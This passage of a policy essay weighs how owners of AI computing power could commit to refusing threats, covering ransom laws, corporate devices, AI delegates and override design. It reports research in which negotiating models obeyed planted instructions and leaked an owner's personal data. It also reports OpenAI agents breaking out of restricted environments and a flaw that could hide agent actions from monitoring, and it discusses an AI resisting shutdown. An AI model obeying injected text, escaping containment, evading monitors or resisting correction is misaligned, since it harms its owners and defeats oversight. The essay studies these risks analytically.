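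Legislators can repeal a law, but they must do it in public and it usually takes time, which gives some protection against a threat with a short deadline. It gives much less against a group that can wait, and a frightened parliament can pass an exception in a day. Sweden's constitution is harder to change because parliament must approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between. A refusal to give in to threats that had the same protection would outlast most sieges, though perhaps not a captivity as long as Gilman's.

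### Italy's freeze on families' assets

Italy went further than penalties and tried to take away the means of paying ransoms. The government issued an emergency decree in January 1991, and parliament confirmed it that March. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (Corte Suprema di Cassazione, 1991) requires the prosecutor in a kidnapping for ransom to ask a judge to freeze the property of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives living with them, and the judge must do so. The judge may also freeze other people's property if there is good reason to think it could go towards the ransom. Owners can still use their property and can ask permission to sell some of it for family or business reasons.

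Anyone who helps get a ransom to the kidnappers commits a crime, except when acting for a close relative. Italian citizens who buy ransom insurance, even abroad, risk one to three years in prison, and the policy is void. The law allows payments under police control to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers. A mother who pays goes unpunished, but she has to find the money outside her own accounts, and the people who provide it may be committing a crime.

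Kidnapping for ransom nearly disappeared from Italy, but most of the fall came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) compiled a database of cases, many by this Calabrian mafia. They count 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 over the next ten years, most of them before the law. They call the law a "weak explanatory factor". Drug trafficking had become more profitable and less risky, and the police had learned to trace callers. Television was turning victims' mothers into national figures, which made each kidnapping more embarrassing for a weak governing coalition. Kidnappers lost the right to prison privileges unless they cooperated. At Luino, state forces shot dead an entire gang before it could carry out a planned abduction.

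Barbieri and Mete also think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, some from secret state funds. The interior ministry seems to have stayed in contact with the gangs while its spokesmen were announcing that contact had ended. If so, the state was evading its own law for the same reason a family would, to free the hostage.

Opponents of the freeze argued that it lengthened captivity. A bill in the Italian Parliament would have repealed it on the grounds that its only effect had been to reduce victims' chances of coming home, and another in the Senate would have left it to the judge's discretion. The freeze was still compulsory in 2009. The evidence on captivity is mixed. In Barbieri and Mete's data, the average kidnapping lasted 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. The average was therefore highest before the freeze was compulsory, although some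 magistrates were already ordering it.

One of them, Vincenzo Calia, froze the accounts of Cesare Casella's relatives after they paid a billion lire in 1988 and the kidnappers called it a first instalment. Casella was held for 743 days before he freed himself. Families in such cases often felt that the magistrate had betrayed them, and looked for other ways to pay.

*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 whose victims survived. In its basic statistical model, the 1991 law made no significant difference to how long captivity lasted, but kidnappings after the law were significantly shorter once the model allowed for a rising trend in length. In the raw data, kidnappings after 1991 either ended within a few days or lasted about 200 days on average. The paper suggests that some kidnappers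 took whatever the family could raise before the police heard, while other families needed months to collect money through friends or business contacts. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, so the pattern could be chance.

For an owner of AI systems, a freeze might stop any one person from transferring more than a small share of the computing power without a judge's order. The owner could not easily borrow a tenth of its computing power from friends, the way a family can borrow cash. But a group that knows about the limit may do what the Sardinian kidnappers seem to have done, and demand only as much as the head of government can hand over before the judge hears of it.

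### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

In late 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to ban public bodies from making ransomware payments. Its law covers state agencies, cities and counties, and also forbids them to communicate with the attackers, as Connell Foley's *Two States Now Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* explains. Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022. Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms* adds that agencies and local governments there must report an attack within 12 hours. Reporting rules also make it harder to pay in secret.

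Other states considered bans with exceptions. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill banning the use of taxpayers' money for ransoms unless the governor authorised it, according to Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*. StateScoop describes the exception as applying when the governor's office declares a disaster emergency. The regional government's problem at the waterworks would qualify. Attackers would need to cause a disaster to be paid under that law, so the exception rewards attacks on hospitals and water supplies over attacks on tax offices.

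James Weaver, North Carolina's head of information technology, told Government Technology that taking negotiation "off the table" lets victims and the state's response team concentrate on restoring services, though some incidents take weeks. The ban has this benefit even if attackers never notice it. Researchers interviewed for the same article doubted that bans would reduce attacks. StateScoop called both laws untested in 2022, and IT-Administrator's *UK*, a German report from December 2026, cites them as still in force but gives no measured effect. An effect would be difficult to measure because Florida's reporting rule would raise the number of recorded attacks even if the true number fell, and because ransomware payments have been falling worldwide. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis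 firm Chainalysis that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, the second yearly fall in a row, and that fewer than 30% of victims paid.

Britain's central government has long had a policy of not paying ransoms, and now plans to turn it into a ban that also covers hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure. In a consultation that opened in January 2025, 72% of respondents supported such a ban, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. The plan seemed to have stalled in 2026, when Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted its absence from the King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws. Then on 3 December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* announced that the ban would go into the National Security Bill. The ban has no legal force until parliament passes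 that bill.

The government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Help Net Security cites a BBC report that organisations which pay will face penalties including fines. A fine on a public hospital mostly moves money from one part of the state to another, so it would do little to deter a manager with locked patient records unless she also risked her own job or money. Medium and large companies may still pay, but CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* says they will have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment.

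Experts at a RUSI workshop in early 2025 mostly expected less money to reach criminals, but some thought the ban unlikely to reduce attacks by much. Most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable, and British victims are probably under a tenth of the world's total. A single owner has the same problem when threateners cannot tell it apart from other owners. The problem should be smaller for a ransomware gang than for a kidnapper, since the gang usually learns whose network it has entered before locking the files. But a gang that recognises a British council can attack a private company instead, so the council is protected but the country is no safer overall.

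A ransomware law also doesn't cover other threats. The regional government could obey a ban like Florida's and still hand over a tenth of its computing power to save the night shift, because the group has locked no files and is not asking for money. To bind AI owners, legislators would have to explicitly ban anyone from conceding computing power or access to AI systems.

### Charters, trusts, boards and heirs

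Companies, foundations and families can write their own rules for successors. The weak point is nearly always that somebody keeps the power to change those rules, so their strength depends on whether the threatener can reach that person.

| Device | How it binds | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in a company's charter | Directors who concede break the company's own rules, and shareholders can sue them | Shareholders with enough votes, or a buyer of the whole company |
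| Trust holding the controlling shares | Trustees must refuse or answer to a court | A court; in some countries, all the beneficiaries acting together |
| Board resolution | Managers need the board's consent to concede | The same board at its next meeting, or shareholders who replace it |
| Condition in a will | An heir who concedes loses the shares | A court that finds the condition contrary to public policy |

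A charter clause does little against a controlling founder, who can change it as easily as he wrote it, but it is more useful against a future manager. It can survive a sale only if someone other than the owner can veto changes to it. The British government, for instance, can block certain changes to the articles of Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, two defence manufacturers, because it holds a special share in each. A company could give a similar share to a foundation whose only task is to protect the company's refusal to give in to threats. In Denmark, where foundations control companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, a foundation's board needs a public authority's approval to change the foundation's purpose.

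Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The company has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That may be sensible for most purposes, but it means a threatener could get around the trustees' refusal to give in by frightening enough shareholders, who may be easier to frighten.

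Formal powers can also fail when the people under them resist. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of those directors were gone. No hostages were involved, and staff would probably press harder if a board's refusal to give in endangered their colleagues' lives. They would also have the access needed to give the group making the threat what it wanted.

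Courts can release an owner from a commitment as well as enforce it. Albert Barnes, an American collector who died in 1951, required his paintings to stay after his death exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. In 2004 a judge allowed the trustees, who were short of money, to move the collection to the city. The Tate also got a court's approval before it paid for the return of its Turners. A judge with a week to decide whether trustees may save a chemist's life will look hard for a way to let them.

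Wills have the same difficulty. A founder could leave his daughter a controlling stake on condition that it passes to a charity if she ever concedes to a threat. This is a forfeit like the one in Schelling's house sale, and the charity would have a reason to sue to enforce it. But if kidnappers took her son, a court may well refuse to punish her for ransoming him, and the charity's directors might be ashamed to ask it to. She might also pay the ransom and give up the company, in which case the kidnappers would still get what they wanted.

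A required delay is easier to defend in court than a flat ban. A charter could require two votes a year apart before anyone hands over more than a set amount of computing power, with no exception for emergencies. Shareholders could still change their minds, but a group would have to hold its hostage for at least a year without being found. The delay would also block transfers in real emergencies, such as lending computing power to a hospital system after an earthquake. Owners will therefore want an exception, and a threatener will try to make its demand qualify for it.

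## Handing the refusal to an AI agent

Charters and wills fail when a threatener can frighten the person with the power to change them. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* describes how to avoid this by sending a negotiator who has no authority to concede. If American officials are free to accept any trade deal, their foreign partners may expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. But if Congress has fixed the terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the partners know the officials cannot concede, so the officials get a better deal.

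Shops do this when they install a safe with a time lock and post a notice that the staff cannot open it. A robber who believes the notice has no reason to threaten the cashier. An owner of AI systems could hand its refusal to a delegate, a person or AI agent with the power to answer threats in the owner's place. For example, the regional government might give an AI agent sole control over transfers of computing power and instruct it to refuse any demand that comes with a threat. On Friday the head of government could still plead with the group at the waterworks, but she could not offer it any computing power.

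Economists call this strategic delegation. It works because the delegate's instructions or interests differ from the owner's. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose only job is to keep a company in its market. The threat of a ruinous price war may scare off an owner who cares about profit, but the manager will stay and fight.

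### When a delegate binds its owner

Delegation helps only if the threatener can see the delegate's instructions, the owner cannot quietly change them, and the delegate carries them out.

On the first requirement, Michael Katz found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that hiring an agent generally fails as a commitment when the other side cannot see the agent's contract, with exceptions such as when outsiders know that the agent is more afraid of risk than its employer. The invented water example shows why hidden contracts usually fail. If the group cannot see the delegate's instructions, they cannot affect whether the group makes a threat. They matter only after a threat, when the government's average loss is 25 if the delegate always refuses and 9 if it decides case by case. So the government does best to announce a refusal and secretly instruct its delegate to decide case by case. A group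 that works this out will expect a concession 80% of the time, whatever the government claims about its delegate.

Some groups will look at the delegate's instructions and others won't. Suppose the groups that look stay away from an owner whose delegate always refuses, and the rest threaten it as they would anyone else. The delegate is then worth having only if more than 64% of groups look. An owner should therefore spend money on making its delegate's instructions widely known, even among people it would rather not talk to. The Soviet Union seems to have missed this point when it reportedly built a system that could launch its nuclear missiles with very little human involvement but, as Leskelä notes, hardly mentioned it to outsiders.

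Secret changes are harder to rule out than secret instructions, because the owner can make them after the group has checked the instructions. But the instructions don't have to be perfectly secure. In the example, the government wants to concede for 80% of hostages. If the group thinks there is a chance x that the government would succeed in changing the instructions in such a case, the probability of yielding is 0.8x, and threats aren't worth making as long as x is below about 0.34. A group that can pick the most valuable hostage will be deterred only if x is below 0.27. An owner that built the delegate and runs it on its own machines may find it hard to convince anyone that x is even that low.

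Human delegates who are told to refuse often give in for the same reasons their employers would. A negotiator hears the hostage on the phone, or learns that the group has followed his daughter to school. An AI agent has no family to threaten, but it has learned from human writing, and companies train their models to avoid causing harm, so pleas on behalf of the night shift may work on it too. The regional government presumably wants its AI systems to care about the night shift in every other part of their work, so it would have to build an exception for threats and convince the group that the exception is real.

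The delegate also has to recognise threats. The group could disguise its demand as an emergency, as it could under a charter with an emergency exception. The head of government could do the same if she had changed her mind and wanted her delegate to allow the transfer.

### Programs that read each other

Instructions written in computer code could be easier to inspect than a promise or a contract. *Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

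Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise betrays. The two copies cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program betrays it, so neither gains by switching, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. In this simple form the method is fragile, because one extra space means a program is no longer an exact copy. Later researchers designed programs that simulate each other or search for a proof of what the other will do.

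Two sides can read each other's code and still not know who should give way. Tennenholtz showed that suitable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the water example, that includes both the stable outcome without a threat and the one in which the group threatens and the government concedes. The second qualifies because a determined group can always make the government lose at least 10.

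A program would be more useful to an owner that wants to concede at random, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile. An official might ignore the random result, but a program that holds the keys to the computing power could draw a number in public, from a random source that neither side controls, and act on it. In the example, the government could then save a quarter of the hostages without inviting threats, and without the penalty of 38.5 that an official would need.

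### Checking what a neural network will do

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would have a compact design that other systems could read. Leskelä points out that recent progress has come mostly from training large neural networks, and researchers cannot yet predict from the billions of numbers in a network what it will do in a new situation. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have a complete map of the connections but understand few of their functions.

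Leskelä describes several ways AI systems might make their commitments believable to one another. The table adapts them to an AI agent that refuses to give in to threats on its owner's behalf.

| Method | Why the group might believe the refusal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | It can examine the delegate and predict its answer | Today's networks are hard to read, and a readable one may be less capable |
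| Arbitrator | A far more capable system, which several parties built together, has checked the delegate | It is expensive and has to keep growing along with the systems it checks |
| Network of trust | Somebody the group already trusts vouches for the delegate | The group may not trust anyone who is in a position to check |
| Automatic device | The mechanism is simple enough to understand | It cannot deal with events its builders did not foresee |
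| Specialised delegate | Outsiders watched the training, which covered only this kind of negotiation | A more capable system may still have to act on its decisions |
| Track record | The delegate has refused before | It may behave differently when the stakes are higher |

A network of trust may work because criminals talk to one another, though it sounds the least likely of these. A gang that would never believe the government may believe another gang that threatened the delegate and got nothing.

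The other side has more reason to verify a refusal than a threat. Leskelä observes that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it, and may not want to hear more. In the example, a group considering a threat avoids a loss of 3 if it learns in time that the delegate will not concede, and the government keeps its hostage. But if the group hopes to win by ignoring refusals, it does better not to check.

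Cryptography can help with part of the checking. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes proofs that a given answer came from a given network. The network's owner can produce these proofs without publishing the network. With them, the government could not show the group one delegate and run another. In 2023 such proofs worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. That delay would be acceptable for a delegate that answers one threat a year, though proofs for a much larger network would take far more computation. The more serious limitation is that proving which network is running does not show how it will answer a message it has never received.

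Sun and colleagues also discuss smart contracts, programs that run on a network of many computers so that no single party can stop or alter them. The government could place a large deposit in one, to be destroyed if it ever hands over computing power under threat. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet, but a smart contract has no third party to pay. However, the program needs data showing that the transfer took place. Sun and colleagues warn that a commitment may rest on inputs that don't match the true state of the world, and a government that concedes in secret would try to make the inputs wrong. They also warn that an intermediary who vouches for agents' code can take a bribe to misreport it, and that no single agent could prove the lie.

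If the group cannot read the network but has a copy of the delegate, it can make the same threat many times and count the concessions. A delegate that conceded 27% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of refusing every time in ten independent trials, so ten refusals in a row would be good evidence that this particular threat is not worth making.

But the group can try thousands of wordings in private, changing the hostage, the deadline and the sender, and then use the one that works. An owner that shows everybody its delegate in order to be believed also helps them find its weak points. If it hides the delegate, outsiders again can't see the instructions that are meant to make its refusal credible.

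The most promising answer is probably to limit what the delegate can do, so that it doesn't matter much what the group persuades it to say. If no message can make the system transfer more than 1% of the computing power in a month, the group gains little from clever wording. Such a limit is a time lock on a larger scale, with the same drawback as a charter's required delay. An AI agent could then talk to the group, stall and gather information about the hostages, while being no more able than the cashier to hand over what the group demands.

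### Whether people believe automated threats more

In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz gave a sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. In one version, an automated launch system reduced human control over whether Russia would carry out the threat. The results supported the prediction that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible and make people more willing to back down.

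The likely reason is the one Schelling gave for negotiators without authority. A Russian president might recoil from nuclear war when the moment came, but a machine would not. By the same reasoning, people should find an automated refusal more credible. Refusing is also a much simpler task for a machine. A launch system has to detect an attack correctly and then launch nuclear weapons, whereas a delegate that refuses only has to leave the computing power where it is, so a faulty sensor is less likely to cause a disaster.

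The experiments give only indirect support to owners who want to refuse. Respondents judged threats, not refusals, and the scenario told them that the system was automated. A group would have only the government's word and whatever it could check for itself. Respondents were also imagining their reactions to a nuclear war between states, and a kidnapper holding a hostage may reason differently. If anything, the experiments show that automation could help the people who make threats.

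### How current models respond to threats

An owner that wanted a delegate today would probably build it from a large language model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

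No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however small, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats mostly failed. Payne could observe the response to 268 nuclear-level actions, and the other side reduced its level of violence after only 25% of them. That fell to 18% when the action involved using tactical nuclear weapons.

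The design of the game partly explains why these models look so firm in refusing to give in. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession nearly always meant losing ground. Hostages and destroyed cities did not affect the score. Payne also considers whether training makes it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or whether they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. He says that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer versions would soon replace the models.

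The models usually responded to threats by escalating, which at a waterworks could kill the workers on the night shift. An owner that cares about its hostages would not want a delegate that behaved this way.

The effect of deadlines should worry such an owner more. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, on the same turn that GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes, Gemini 3 Flash predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it did. Since the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate their effect from the scenarios' effect. Still, threats usually come with a deadline, and an agent's record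 in negotiations without one may be a poor guide to how it will respond.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 prompts, made by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In scenarios about whether to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, but it hardly matters to a group considering a threat whether a delegate concedes for that reason or because of its values.

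How a model responds also depends on its instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a prompt for their experiments that tells an agent never to give in to silly, underwhelming or non-credible threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. Its examples of threats to ignore include a protester who will stop watering his houseplants unless a company withdraws a product. Publishing such instructions for a delegate would invite threats, because a group that read them would learn that a sufficiently severe and credible threat would work.

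*Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models keep to the limits their owners set, using 1,435 invented negotiations over things like refunds, hospital bills and second-hand goods. Each model was told the worst deal its owner would accept and which steps needed the owner's approval. The other side followed a script and used one of seven approaches, such as false urgency, a claim that an offer was final, or an instruction hidden in a message.

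The models agreed to something worse than the owner's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. They were much worse at keeping the limit secret, revealing it in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Altogether, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the owner. The best model represented its owner properly 75% of the time. A simple rule-based program, written by someone who knew how the test worked, did so 92% of the time.

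A delegate that may concede for hostages above a certain value needs to keep that threshold secret. If the government's delegate reveals that it will concede to save more than forty lives, the next group will take fifty hostages. A delegate that always refuses has little need for secrecy because it has no threshold to hide.

The hidden instructions did the most damage. The models followed instructions planted in the other side's messages between 5% and 57% of the time. One message, posing as an automated compliance check, asked for the owner's passport number and home address, and the model supplied both. False urgency and invented legal limits had no clear effect on how often the models broke their duties. The pressures that work on human negotiators may therefore poorly predict what works on an AI delegate, and a group is likely to find that out by experiment before an owner does.

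Liu also tried putting a program between one of the models and its binding actions to block any agreement that lacked the required approval. This removed nearly all of the unauthorised agreements but did nothing to stop the model revealing secrets. The result supports limiting what a delegate can do, but it comes from one fairly small model. None of the 17 models tested was among the most capable then available, and nobody in the test threatened to hurt anyone.

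None of these studies can measure whether a refusal deters threats. Payne's games begin with the crisis already under way, and Liu's scripted opponents always take part, so no threatener can see the delegate and decide not to start a confrontation. A model may also treat an invented hostage differently from a real one.

### Threateners with delegates of their own

Threateners can delegate too. Schelling remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that extortionists use thugs and sadists partly because victims can believe that such people will do what their employer might shrink from. An AI agent could also make threats believable, and more cheaply. If it found victims and conducted the negotiations, a threat might cost the group in the water example 0.5 instead of 2. The break-even yield probability would then fall from 27% to 14%, and the penalty needed to deter the group would rise from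 26.4 to 33.2. If the costs of making a threat and of being refused fell almost to zero, any owner that sometimes conceded would be worth threatening.

A threatener will find it harder to prove a commitment than to make one. As Leskelä notes, a kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill his hostages. The victim can also decline to examine any proof the kidnapper offers. Leskelä makes an exception for very simple devices that need little explanation, such as a timer on the museum's explosives.

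When both sides can commit themselves in advance, each may try to do it first, because the other then does best to give way. Researchers call this a commitment race. Committing first helps only if the other side learns of it before making its own commitment, so each side has a reason to commit early, announce it, and then avoid hearing about the other's commitments.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes the race as a period before two AI agents know each other's final programs. During that period, an agent can bind itself to part of a policy, prepare by thinking or by developing better ways to prove its commitments, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other agent. Suppose the government's agent wants to commit to a careful policy but cannot yet prove that it has done so. If it keeps listening, the group's agent may commit to a large demand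 in the hope of influencing it. The government's agent can close the channel to show that this won't work, but DiGiovanni points out that the group's agent may do the same.

If each agent binds itself without knowing what the other has done, the group makes the threat, the government refuses and the hostage dies, even though both agents followed their instructions. Human negotiators take days to reach this point, so somebody may step in first, but two AI agents might reach it in seconds.

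DiGiovanni's agents can avoid some of these collisions with conditional programs. An agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other will accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if it gets less. This makes sense when both sides have a claim to what they are dividing. It suits a refusal much less well, because a government that hands over half of the computing power has still rewarded the threat. The model also assumes fully believable commitments and only two agents, so it leaves out the other groups that would hear about the settlement.

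Owners do have one advantage in this race, because they can commit before they have an opponent. The regional government could set up its delegate years before anybody thinks of seizing the waterworks. A group that forms later cannot influence a decision already made, provided it believes the decision is final. But the earlier an owner binds itself, the less it knows about the threats it will face. A delegate set up today would apply today's definition of a threat to demands that nobody has yet imagined. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may want to make partial commitments early and leave the rest until they know more. The government could, for example, fix a limit on transfers now and write detailed instructions later, though a group might hurry to strike in between.

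Payne's games between copies of the same model show that two delegates can believe each other and still end in disaster. The two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other as highly credible, yet they escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. Each pair played only once, but the outcomes seem to have differed because each Claude expected its opponent to escalate and each GPT-5.2 expected restraint.

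## Whether the owner can still overrule the agent

The models in Payne's games had no owners who could change their orders. The regional government's agent has an owner, and a faithful agent obeys its owner. In January the head of government instructs it to refuse any demand that comes with a threat. On Friday, when the first patients reach hospital, she instructs it to hand over a tenth of the computing power, and it does. Giving the decision to such an agent doesn't commit the government to refusing, because the group only has to frighten her into changing the instruction.

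In the invented example, if the agent never yields but the government would yield for 80% of hostages, the threat is worth making once the group thinks the government has more than about a one-in-three chance of regaining control. The group will count every route to regaining control that it can think of. An engineer might retrain the agent, a supplier might replace it, someone might have kept a master password, or an official might restart the machines under human control. Four independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of working, give a combined chance of about 34%, just enough to make the threat worthwhile.

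Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They observe that when people use AI agents to make deterrent threats believable, the commitments may be credible only "to the extent that a human cannot intervene". That gives people a reason to remove themselves from decisions where a mistake could be disastrous. The override, meaning the owner's power to countermand, retrain or replace its agent, therefore protects the owner against a faulty agent but is also the group's best hope of being paid.

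### January's orders and Friday's

The government's agent has two conflicting orders from the same person, and it would normally follow the later one. Wei Dai questioned whether that kind of deference serves people well. He was responding to Christiano, who hoped that AI systems working for people could match whatever strategy a hostile AI found. Dai argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for its user's long-term good, especially if hostile AIs are looking for mistakes to exploit. Paying on Friday could be such a mistake.

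Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind, such as gaining influence and staying in control of it, and that the AI should go by what its user would want on reflection. Dai objected that such an AI might conclude that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to switch it off. That AI would not be corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an agent that isn't corrigible, but thought it might be wise to insist on corrigibility anyway, for robustness.

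"On reflection" doesn't settle what the agent should do about the night shift. The head of government reflected in January and chose to refuse. By Friday she may have thought about it even harder and concluded, as Parfit would, that refusing now helps nobody. An agent that decided she didn't really mean Friday's order would be overruling its owner on its own judgement, and could do the same in matters that have nothing to do with hostages. It seems safer for her to decide in January which order the agent should follow if her orders conflict, and how hard it should be for her to change her mind.

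### Three designs for the override

| Design | Whom the group can pressure | How the owner corrects errors | Whether retraining or replacing the model undoes the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can override at once | The head of government, and anyone who can influence her | Immediately | Yes, within hours or days |
| An override needs a delay or several key-holders | The key-holders, or the owner for as long as the group can hold out | Slowly, and one stubborn key-holder can block it | Yes, unless the delay or the keys also apply to retraining and replacement |
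| Nobody can override | Nobody, if the design works | It can't | No, but the model can't be improved either |

Requiring more officials to approve a concession helps less than it seems to, because officials who live in the same city and see the same photographs of the night shift won't decide independently. If three officials must all agree, but they value hostages as the government does, they will want to concede for the same 80% of hostages, and the group making the threat will be no worse off. Even if each official decided independently, with an 80% chance of conceding, it would take six of them to bring the chance of a concession below the break-even point.

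A single key-holder who cares less about the hostages would do more to deter threats. Suppose a bank in another country holds a key, and values the computing power fully but each hostage at only a quarter of what it is worth to the government. The bank will agree to a concession only when the hostage is worth more than 40 to the government. This happens 20% of the time, which is rare enough to deter a group that takes a hostage at random. To deter a group that picks the most valuable hostage, the bank must value hostages at no more than a fifth of what the government does. An owner that cares about its people may find it hard to choose a key-holder because he cares less about them. The group can also threaten the bank manager's own children, whom he values fully.

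A delay forces the group to hold its hostage for longer. Suppose the police have a one-in-ten chance each week of freeing the hostage, and the group loses only the 2 it has already spent if they succeed. If the government will concede for 80% of hostages once the delay is over, the delay has to last at least 13 weeks to deter the group. If public pressure also makes refusing worse by 1 each week, the government will be ready to concede for any hostage by the end of the delay, which then has to last 16 weeks. Ana Ruiz would spend all that time in captivity. A few weeks would probably be enough to deter a group surrounded by police at a waterworks.

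Retraining or replacing the model is the easiest way round either arrangement. A government whose rules cover only its orders to the agent could still install an agent that gives in more readily. The delay or the keys must therefore cover any change to who or what controls the computing power. Even an update made for other reasons may affect the refusal, because models from different developers or generations can respond differently to the same threat. Owners that replace their models several times a year would have to retest the refusal each time.

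If nobody can override the agent, the owner also has to give up routine updates. Attackers will keep improving while the agent stays the same, and a group that finds a message that persuades it can reuse that message for as long as the agent is in service. The owner would also need someone else to run the machines, since an owner with physical access to them can usually regain control.

### What it costs to give up control

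The power to override doesn't always prevent a disaster. Hammond and colleagues mention an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. A government dealing with kidnappers usually has days or weeks, so an override would be more useful to it, both for correcting a faulty agent and for giving in.

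It is hard to estimate how often an owner would need to correct its agent, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the power to stop an agent is very important. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many research projects involving OpenAI's new model Astra stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

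Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards would add 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

In September OpenAI halted training for the second time in three months, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security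 overhaul*). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

None of these agents was upholding a refusal to give in to threats, and most owners won't run experiments as risky as OpenAI's. But OpenAI had to stop its agents twice, even though it had built them and ran them on its own systems. A regional government that buys its agent from a developer will know less about it than OpenAI knew about its own.

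The example gives a rough idea of how large a risk is worth taking. Suppose the government would otherwise face one threat a year and lose 9 each time, and an agent that nobody can override would deter every threat. If a tenth of the computing power is worth 10, the whole centre is worth about 100, so the agent is worth having only if the chance that it ruins the centre is below 9% a year. A government that expects one threat in ten years can accept a chance of only 0.9% a year. Few owners could show that the risk from an agent they cannot stop is that low, and the calculation leaves out any harm to people.

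Hammond and colleagues suggest that researchers look for AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. That could work for a trade agreement, but a hostage-taker wants the other side to renegotiate its commitment not to give in.

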